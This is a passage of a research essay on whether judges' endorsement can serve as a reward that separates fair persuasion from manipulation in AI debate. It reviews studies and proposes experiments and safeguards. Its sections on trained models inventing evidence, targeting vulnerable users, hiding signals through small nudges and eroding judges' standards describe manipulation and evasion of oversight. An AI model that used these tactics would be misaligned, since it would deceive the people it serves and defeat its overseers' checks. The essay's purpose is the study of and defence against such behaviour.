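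In 2025 it emerged that some of the accounts arguing on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView had been bots. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes how a University of Zurich team posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 to measure whether they changed people's minds. The team checked the replies for harmful content before posting them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posted more than a thousand comments. Some used invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

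The researchers eventually told the forum's moderators. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. In late April the moderators informed the forum's 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Users then learned that machines had written some of the arguments, sometimes under false identities, and that researchers had been studying whether users could be persuaded.

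"This was psychological manipulation," the moderators said in a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The article also reports that the community rejected the researchers' defence and insisted on a forum free of bots, where people consent to taking part. It adds that Reddit banned the accounts and that its top lawyer, Ben Lee, condemned the project on moral and legal grounds. The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university later said the results would remain unpublished and that it was investigating.

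This is good evidence that people can strongly condemn the way someone tried to change their minds. It is much weaker evidence about endorsement in a debate. Most of the 3.8 million users can't have exchanged arguments with a bot, and nobody appears to have counted how many of those who awarded a delta took it back or returned to their old view. The objections were mainly about secrecy, false identities and the lack of consent. Ruth has agreed to judge a debate and knows that both debaters are AI systems, so most of these objections wouldn't apply to her.

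The people who protested also didn't distinguish between good and bad arguments. A user who changed his mind because of a survivor's testimony lost his reason when he learned that the survivor didn't exist. Another might have read a bot's argument that didn't depend on who wrote it, and could reasonably keep his new view while condemning the experiment. He would then hold a view without approving of how he came to it, as Ruth does when she remains persuaded by a guilt trip she disowns. To learn how often this happened, someone would have to show the persuaded users the reply that moved them, tell them what was false about its author, and ask separately what they think of the method and whether they still hold the view. The explanations they gave before they knew would at least show what they thought had persuaded them.

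### Thumbs up and later regret

Other evidence about approval comes from ordinary conversations with Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 while protecting users' privacy. It looked for conversations that could disempower people by distorting their beliefs about reality, taking over their value judgments, or taking over decisions that ought to express their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations.

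In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds. These users had received no disclosure, so their ratings suggest that approval collected straight after a conversation is a poor guide to whether the influence was healthy. But a rating covers the whole conversation and doesn't show what the same user would have thought of a better answer. Many users had also asked for what they got, repeatedly seeking confirmation that they were right or a verdict on someone in their lives.

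Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages written or coached by Claude to romantic interests, relatives or former partners. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, people had come to believe conspiracy theories and other distortions that Claude had confirmed. They often acted on these beliefs, and most still held them. Conversations with signs that people had adopted false beliefs also had above-average ratings, while those in which people had acted against their values had much lower ones.

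The low ratings are less informative than they look, because the classifier often recognised this kind of harm by the user's regret. Many of the messages led to rejection, blocking or a worse argument, so the senders may have learned from the consequences that something was wrong. Ruth is unlikely to experience anything like this after a debate about octopuses, so she would have to learn it from the disclosure alone. Regret may also depend on the result. Someone who had won back a former partner with borrowed words might never have complained that they weren't really hers.

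In the main sample, the researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, the category closest to a moral debate. They warn that they may have missed some, because they could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm during the same conversation. People may be least likely to notice when an AI system changes their values, and the endorsement reward relies on them noticing such changes.

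The study also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer and can supply the reward during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers gave Claude 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, and used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. Selecting answers this way didn't change the proportion of disempowering answers much. So the model didn't show the strong preference for disempowering answers that users' ratings might suggest, but it didn't reliably correct for that preference either.

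### Asking whether someone became wiser

A thumbs-up rating is a crude way to ask people about a change in values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a better question in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, and their work is probably the closest anyone has come to collecting the endorsement needed for the reward. They built a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a particular situation. They collected participants' values on cards and grouped those that might be more or less wise versions of one another. An AI model then wrote stories about fictional people who had moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers added a link between the two values to the graph.

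They defined a wiser value as one that clarifies what was really important in the old value, or balances it with other important values. Ruth could apply this to herself. The argument about pigs clarified something she already cared about, by showing her that what she disliked about pig farms also applied to octopuses, while the guilt trip clarified nothing. Asking whether her new value is wiser would also avoid the difficulty with judging a debater only by the standards she held beforehand, because her earlier values would count but she wouldn't have to keep them.

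However, participants were judging where the fictional person ended up more than how she got there. If a guilt trip had moved her between the same two values, she would still count as wiser under the definition. The researchers had also designed the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect how the stories were written. Judging other people's changes protected participants from being won over by whoever caused them, but it also meant they lacked Ruth's knowledge of what the debate was like.

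Most participants said they had learned something about other people's values (70.3%) and gained respect for the others (75.2%). These are good reasons to run such a process, though they don't show that the majority was right about wisdom.

To make the method directly relevant, researchers could keep the two values the same and vary what changes the person's mind, using a sound argument in one version of the story and a guilt trip in the other. If participants called her equally wise in both, researchers would need to ask a separate question about how her mind was changed.

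### The experiment nobody has run

To find out whether judges withdraw approval from manipulation but keep it for fair argument, researchers need the four groups that the DISARM experiment lacked, with an honest and a manipulative debater each tested with and without a disclosure. The opposing debater would always be honest. The first questions should be ones that people disagree about but that have known answers, such as the claims about COVID-19 that Rahman and colleagues used.

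Each debater should argue for the right answer half the time, so that researchers don't confuse manipulation with being wrong. An honest debater assigned to the wrong side would present the real evidence for it and acknowledge the main evidence against it. The groups without a disclosure should read a neutral text of the same length and then answer the same questions, which would avoid the gap in Loewenstein and colleagues' design. Disclosures should take the same form for honest and manipulative debaters, because judges might otherwise treat receiving one as an accusation.

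All judges would give their credence before the debate (p0), after it (p1) and after the disclosure or neutral text (p2). They would then say how far they endorse the way their belief changed (e). These answers provide most of what the break-even condition requires, as the table shows. Changes count as positive when they favour the debater under test.

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Dh and Dm, the average change from honest argument and from manipulation | Average p1 − p0 for each kind of debater |
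| h and m, how often judges endorse each kind of change | Average e for each kind of debater, among judges who read a disclosure |
| The share of each change that survives | Average p2 − p0 divided by average p1 − p0, among the same judges |
| What the disclosure itself does | The difference in e and p2 between judges who read a disclosure and those who didn't |

Researchers should also calculate e × (p1 − p0) for each judge and average the results, in case judges endorse large changes more often than small ones.

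The researchers would know what they had told the manipulative debater to do, so they could disclose all of it. The experiment therefore wouldn't measure d, the fraction of manipulation that a disclosure reveals. Instead, m would show how often people endorse manipulation they know about, which the break-even calculations had to assume. If m were above the threshold even with full disclosure, a better author for the disclosure wouldn't fix the reward. If m were well below it, researchers could repeat the experiment with disclosures written by the opponent or a third model and see how much m rises. They could also test the timing, since people in DISARM rated the advice higher after a debrief at the end than with disclosures along the way.

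Knowing the answers would allow two further checks. Researchers could count how many judges reached the truth through an honest debater and then abandoned it after reading the disclosure. They could also wait until every judge had given a final credence, then tell a random half the right answer just before asking the endorsement question. If those judges often disowned an honest debater after learning that it had argued for the wrong answer, they would be grading the conclusion instead of the method. Only the judges who hadn't been told the answer should count towards h and m.

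Disclosure might reduce the effect of manipulation by 5 points more than it reduces the effect of honest argument. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 720 judges in each of four groups, if beliefs varied as much as they did in DISARM (a standard deviation of 24 points). At $7 each, the total of about 2,900 judges would cost roughly $20,000, which is manageable.

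Researchers could then run the same four groups on octopus farming. Nobody could check whether the judges' conclusions were right, but the researchers would still know which debater they had told to manipulate, so they could take the same measurements. Judges may well forgive a guilt trip about animal suffering that they would condemn in an argument about vaccines. If so, endorsement rates from factual questions would make the reward look safer on moral questions than it is.

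## What debaters would learn from this reward

Even a reassuring result from that experiment would apply only to the debaters tested. They would be following instructions, and neither would gain anything from Ruth's endorsement. Training on an endorsement reward would change that, because a debater would keep whichever methods earned the most reward.

### When a measurement becomes a reward

Suppose researchers try out 100 kinds of manipulation, each of which moves judges by 15 points. Judges endorse 95 of them 37% of the time and the other five 95% of the time. The average endorsement rate is about 40%, just below the break-even rate of 43% from the earlier example, so manipulation earns an average of 6.0 points, slightly less than the 6.4 for honest argument. But training makes a debater more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, so after enough of it the debater may use little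 besides the five methods that judges usually endorse, which earn an average of 14.25 points each.

Ruth's answers would also become worse evidence. Suppose half of all belief changes come from manipulation. Before training, her endorsement raises the probability that a change was honest from 50% to 67%. Once manipulative debaters use only the five forgiven methods, her endorsement lowers that probability from 50% to 46%, because judges now endorse manipulation more often than honest argument. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target.

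Training would also improve honest argument, since a debater could learn which sound arguments move judges most and how to explain them clearly. The danger is that manipulation has more room to improve, because a dishonest debater can use anything that persuades judges, not only the facts and arguments available to an honest one.

### Earning approval as well as belief

The gated reward multiplies Ruth's belief change by her endorsement of it, so a debater can earn more by moving her further or by getting her to approve more. Raising her endorsement from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the reward by 60%, as much as moving her 16 points instead of 10. A debater could raise her endorsement in welcome ways, such as citing sources and admitting weak points. But it could also praise her independence of mind, so that disowning her new view would feel like admitting she had been gullible. The opponent has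 the reverse incentive and would try to make her regret being persuaded by sound arguments. The two pressures might cancel out, but they wouldn't necessarily leave her with the answer she would have given after careful thought.

The reward also depends on how an influence sounds when someone describes it. Ruth will probably object if she reads that the debater shamed her, but not if she reads that it opened with the evidence on pain. Training would therefore push debaters away from open pressure and towards selection, emphasis and ordering, which sound like ordinary editing. Getting debaters to stop shaming people would be real progress, but they might still influence Ruth just as much in ways that are harder to object to.

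Holland and colleagues show mathematically how much a debater can communicate through small choices. In their model, a debater works through a long computation and reports at each step how likely the next result is. A cross-examiner can challenge any report, and a verifier then checks it against a trusted source. The verifier has to tolerate small errors, because even an honest debater can only estimate these probabilities. A debater can exploit this by nudging every report up or down to signal something irrelevant to the question. Small enough nudges hardly affect its chance of winning, but the information they reveal grows with the number of rounds until there is nothing left to reveal. In a more everyday example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance.

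Holland and colleagues add that extra reward for accuracy generally doesn't prevent such signalling, because the debater may gain more from its other goal than it loses on accuracy. Their results concern information rather than human beliefs, and the researchers assume the hidden goal instead of showing that training produces one. In the octopus debate, the reward would give the debater such a goal, to shift Ruth's view without doing anything she would disown. The debater could achieve that over a whole debate with a slant too slight to notice in any one sentence.

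They propose letting the cross-examiner also challenge the average error over a series of recent rounds. A debater whose nudges are large enough for this check to detect then wins at most one in 150 debates, while an unbiased debater defending a true claim still wins at least three in five. Checking longer series catches smaller nudges but gives the verifier more work. A disclosure could similarly show Ruth that 19 of the 20 findings a debater cited favoured its own side, though that may be because the evidence itself is one-sided.

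A debater could also try to change what Ruth regards as a fair argument. This can be legitimate, as when the debater persuades her that not every appeal to feeling is cheating. But the debater benefits from any standard that excuses its own methods, even a bad one, and it can teach her that standard shortly before she applies it. Over many debates, this could gradually change her standards, which is what her early list of objectionable methods was meant to detect.

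### Sound arguments that judges resent

An endorsement reward could also teach debaters to avoid good arguments. Suppose Ruth defends octopus farms because people need the work. A debater points out that she wanted fur farms closed, although people worked there too. She has to find a relevant difference or admit that jobs matter to her only when she enjoys what the workers produce. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but she may well resent it.

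Suppose the charge of hypocrisy moves judges by 12 points on average, but only 45% of them endorse the change because the rest feel insulted. It earns 5.4 points under the gated reward. A milder argument that moves judges by 8 points and that 80% endorse earns 6.4, so the debater learns to drop the stronger argument. If researchers also subtract the changes that judges disown, the charge of hypocrisy loses 1.2 points. The debater would have kept it under a reward for persuasion alone, so in this respect the endorsement reward is worse than the one it is meant to replace.

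The loss would be hard to detect, because a disclosure of what happened in the debate can't show the effect of an argument nobody made. The opponent has no reason to make it either. Moral debates may be especially vulnerable, since people often benefit from their moral mistakes and dislike hearing about them.

The wording of the endorsement question could help. Ruth might accept that debaters on either side should be allowed to point out inconsistencies, even though she disliked hearing about her own. That would also help her distinguish the charge of hypocrisy from a guilt trip. The charge points to two of her judgements that seem to conflict, which she can check, while the guilt trip is only a claim that she ought to feel bad. But both are unpleasant, and she may not see the difference while she is still annoyed.

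### Models trained on approval

Nobody has trained debaters with an endorsement reward, so the closest evidence comes from models trained on other kinds of approval. The best-known result now looks weaker than when it was published. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a model usually learns to earn high scores from a second model that imitates people's ratings. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers, or to write programs. For the programs, they replaced the second model with two simple tests, because evaluators tended to rely on such tests.

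Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. They approved the models' work more often after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the task and the reward, although the work was hardly any more correct. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence that was more convincing, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own quick tests.

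In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results. They found that the software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The model that supplied the reward hadn't seen the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they used a newer model, supplied the full stories and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the original cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose.

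Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with people. They also don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism makes the 2024 figures a poor guide to how much ordinary training leads models to mislead people. It is less reassuring about moral debate, where the judge has no answer to look up and is in some ways like the reward model that wasn't given the story.

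Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Because the users' weaknesses were built into the simulation, the study shows that training can produce this behavior, but not how many real people are vulnerable to it.

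Targeting of this kind could escape the break-even test. If honest argument earns 6.4 points from most judges but manipulation earns 15 from a vulnerable 2%, targeting those judges raises the average reward only to about 6.6, but training could still favour it. The overall endorsement rate would rise from 80% to 80.4%, too little for anyone to notice. To detect the targeting, researchers would have to compare how a debater treats different judges. They could also keep information about the judge from the debater, but then the debater couldn't address Ruth's particular reasons for doubting that octopus farming is wrong.

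### Feedback after the consequences

A later experiment supports asking people for feedback after they have learned more. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, diners and students. In the shopping task, a customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot could see product details that the customer couldn't. A language model played the customer and gave the feedback during training. In one version, it gave feedback right after the conversation. In the other, it first saw the simulated results of its decision, such as whether the television it had bought met the requirement.

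With immediate feedback, the customer's satisfaction rose during training while the value of its purchases fell. One chatbot learned to claim 8K resolution for products that didn't have it. Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots trained on immediate feedback and on hindsight with 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, people rated the two versions about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 for immediate feedback and 3.71 for hindsight. The regret rates, based on whether buyers returned the product, were 64% and 23%, respectively.

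This is the best training evidence for the endorsement proposal, because the second chatbot was rewarded only for satisfaction that lasted once the customer knew more. But Liang and colleagues explain that the method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, and the comparison fails on this point. Because of that independence, a chatbot can't earn a higher reward by creating false hopes, even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

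Some parts of a disclosure are similarly independent of the debater. For example, the debater can't change whether most moral philosophers oppose octopus farming, so training would probably discourage it from inventing a consensus. But no later event will show Ruth whether octopus farming is wrong, whereas the customer in the shopping experiment learned from the television's resolution that the chatbot had lied. The debater can also influence the standards Ruth uses to judge the disclosure, while the customer's requirement was fixed from the start.

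### Safeguards and their costs

One safeguard is to collect endorsements from outsiders, whose standards the debater hasn't had a chance to change. But the debater can still learn which methods look acceptable to outsiders. If they read the transcript, it may influence them as well, and if they read only a summary, the debater benefits from whatever the summary leaves out. Paying three outsiders per debate the $7 that Smith and colleagues paid each participant would add $210,000 to the cost of a training run of 10,000 debates.

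Researchers could also reward the opponent for exposing manipulation. Kenton and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, because an opposing critic largely prevented a model from exploiting its judge. However, rewarding each successful accusation would strengthen the opponent's incentive to call sound arguments tricks, and the opponent might let a trick pass in order to expose it later. Penalising false accusations would help only if someone could tell which accusations were false.

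Researchers can solve part of this problem by planting manipulation in some of the debates used to train the opponent. They then know which accusations are correct, even if they don't know whether octopus farming is wrong. But debaters may invent methods unlike the planted ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that used a model's internal activity to identify wrong programs. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than guessing on the model that had learned from the reward. The problems with their training setup make this result tentative, but researchers should still test an opponent on manipulation that debaters have learned for themselves.

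Endorsement would keep more of its value as evidence if it were used as an audit rather than a reward. Researchers would train debaters on something else, then collect endorsements from a sample of debates and refuse to use a model that did badly. The debaters would have no direct incentive to win approval, and the charge of hypocrisy would not lower their reward during training. But an audit can find manipulation without removing the reward that produced it. If debaters are rewarded for raw persuasion, every model may fail the audit.

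Researchers would then be tempted to keep retraining until a model passed. If each manipulative model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 will pass is 64%. Researchers who did this would be optimising against the audit, though more slowly than a training algorithm would. They could set aside new judges and questions for a final check, but this costs more and works only if they don't repeat it.

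A veto is a compromise between a reward and an audit. A debater gets no credit for a change of mind that judges reject and no extra credit for approval above the minimum, so it has no incentive to turn mild approval into enthusiasm. It still has an incentive to get past the veto. The yes-or-no version of the gated reward is already a veto on each change. If panels use the veto rarely, to reject methods such as inventing studies, debaters get less feedback to exploit, but more manipulation gets through.

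Finally, researchers could limit how much belief change earns a reward in one debate, which is less restrictive than limiting how far Ruth may change her mind. If only the first 10 points counted, honest argument that always moves judges by 8 would still earn 6.4. Manipulation that moves them by 15 would need an endorsement rate of 64% to match it, instead of 43%. The limit would protect against most of the 100 methods in the earlier example, but each of the five forgiven ones would still earn 9.5. It would also remove the incentive to look for the best arguments, since one that ought to move Ruth by 30 points would earn no more than one that ought to move her by 10.

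The audit seems the best safeguard to start with, because it shows whether judges' approval separates persuasion from manipulation before debaters learn to exploit that approval. The limit on rewarded change is easy to add to any of the other safeguards.

### Can any test of manipulation hold up?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can define manipulation well enough to build a powerful AI around the definition. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that people think someone was manipulated when they trace her action to another person's free will instead of her own. This assumes that her own will has no earlier causes, but her deepest desires also depend on her biology and surroundings, including what an AI tells her. The better an AI can predict how people will respond, the less use it will have for the idea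 that some of their choices are purely their own.

Byrnes also thinks that people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. He points out that people who become good at influencing others usually describe this as inspiration or leadership, and he expects that an AI could excuse itself in the same way.

He considers several replacements for the intuitive definition and rejects each for his purposes. One is that an AI should leave people wanting what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, but even accurate information can change what people want. Another is that it should have no preference about what people end up believing, but then it would be bad at explaining anything difficult, because a good teacher cares whether her students understand.

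The closest alternative to the endorsement reward is to have an AI learn which interactions people consider good or bad. Byrnes objects that an AI with goals of its own might gradually change people's judgement and culture until they approved of its actions. He also says that people should ideally judge an interaction before it happens, because a brainwashed person would be happy afterwards to have been brainwashed. He isn't certain that the approach would fail, but he doesn't trust it to restrain an AI pursuing some other goal.

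One commenter on the post agrees that the problem has no perfect solution but thinks people could draw the line well enough in practice by telling an AI to avoid anything they would consider manipulative and to ask them about borderline cases. Another commenter replies that an AI optimising for some other goal would find whatever got past both the person and its own check for manipulation, and that the result would still look manipulative to anyone not under its influence. This is the same problem as with the five forgiven methods, except that a far more capable system would be searching for such methods.

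A third commenter describes a proposal in which an AI acts only if a person's possible future selves would approve on the whole, including those it would have influenced differently. Researchers could try something similar in debate by having judges who were persuaded by the other side assess the same methods. A debater that persuaded Ruth would then also need approval from people who ended up disagreeing with her. The commenter expects the original proposal to fail for extremely intelligent systems, but that doesn't rule it out for today's debaters.

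Byrnes wants a concept that would restrain an AI much more capable than the people it advises, but an endorsement reward for present-day debaters only has to do better than a reward for persuasion alone. Even a fallible test would probably discourage false claims that a disclosure can expose, and perhaps open shaming too. That could be a real improvement even if philosophers never agree on a definition of manipulation.

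However, training against a fallible test removes the manipulation that judges recognise and leaves the rest. Debates might then look fairer than they are, and researchers might stop looking for problems. Kenton and colleagues' early critics won by writing longer texts, but that trick was easy to see. Researchers would therefore need checks that are not used in training, such as replaying debates without suspect passages, and would need to repeat them as debaters improved. If debaters become much better at predicting which manipulation judges will forgive than researchers are at finding it, Byrnes's objection would apply here too.
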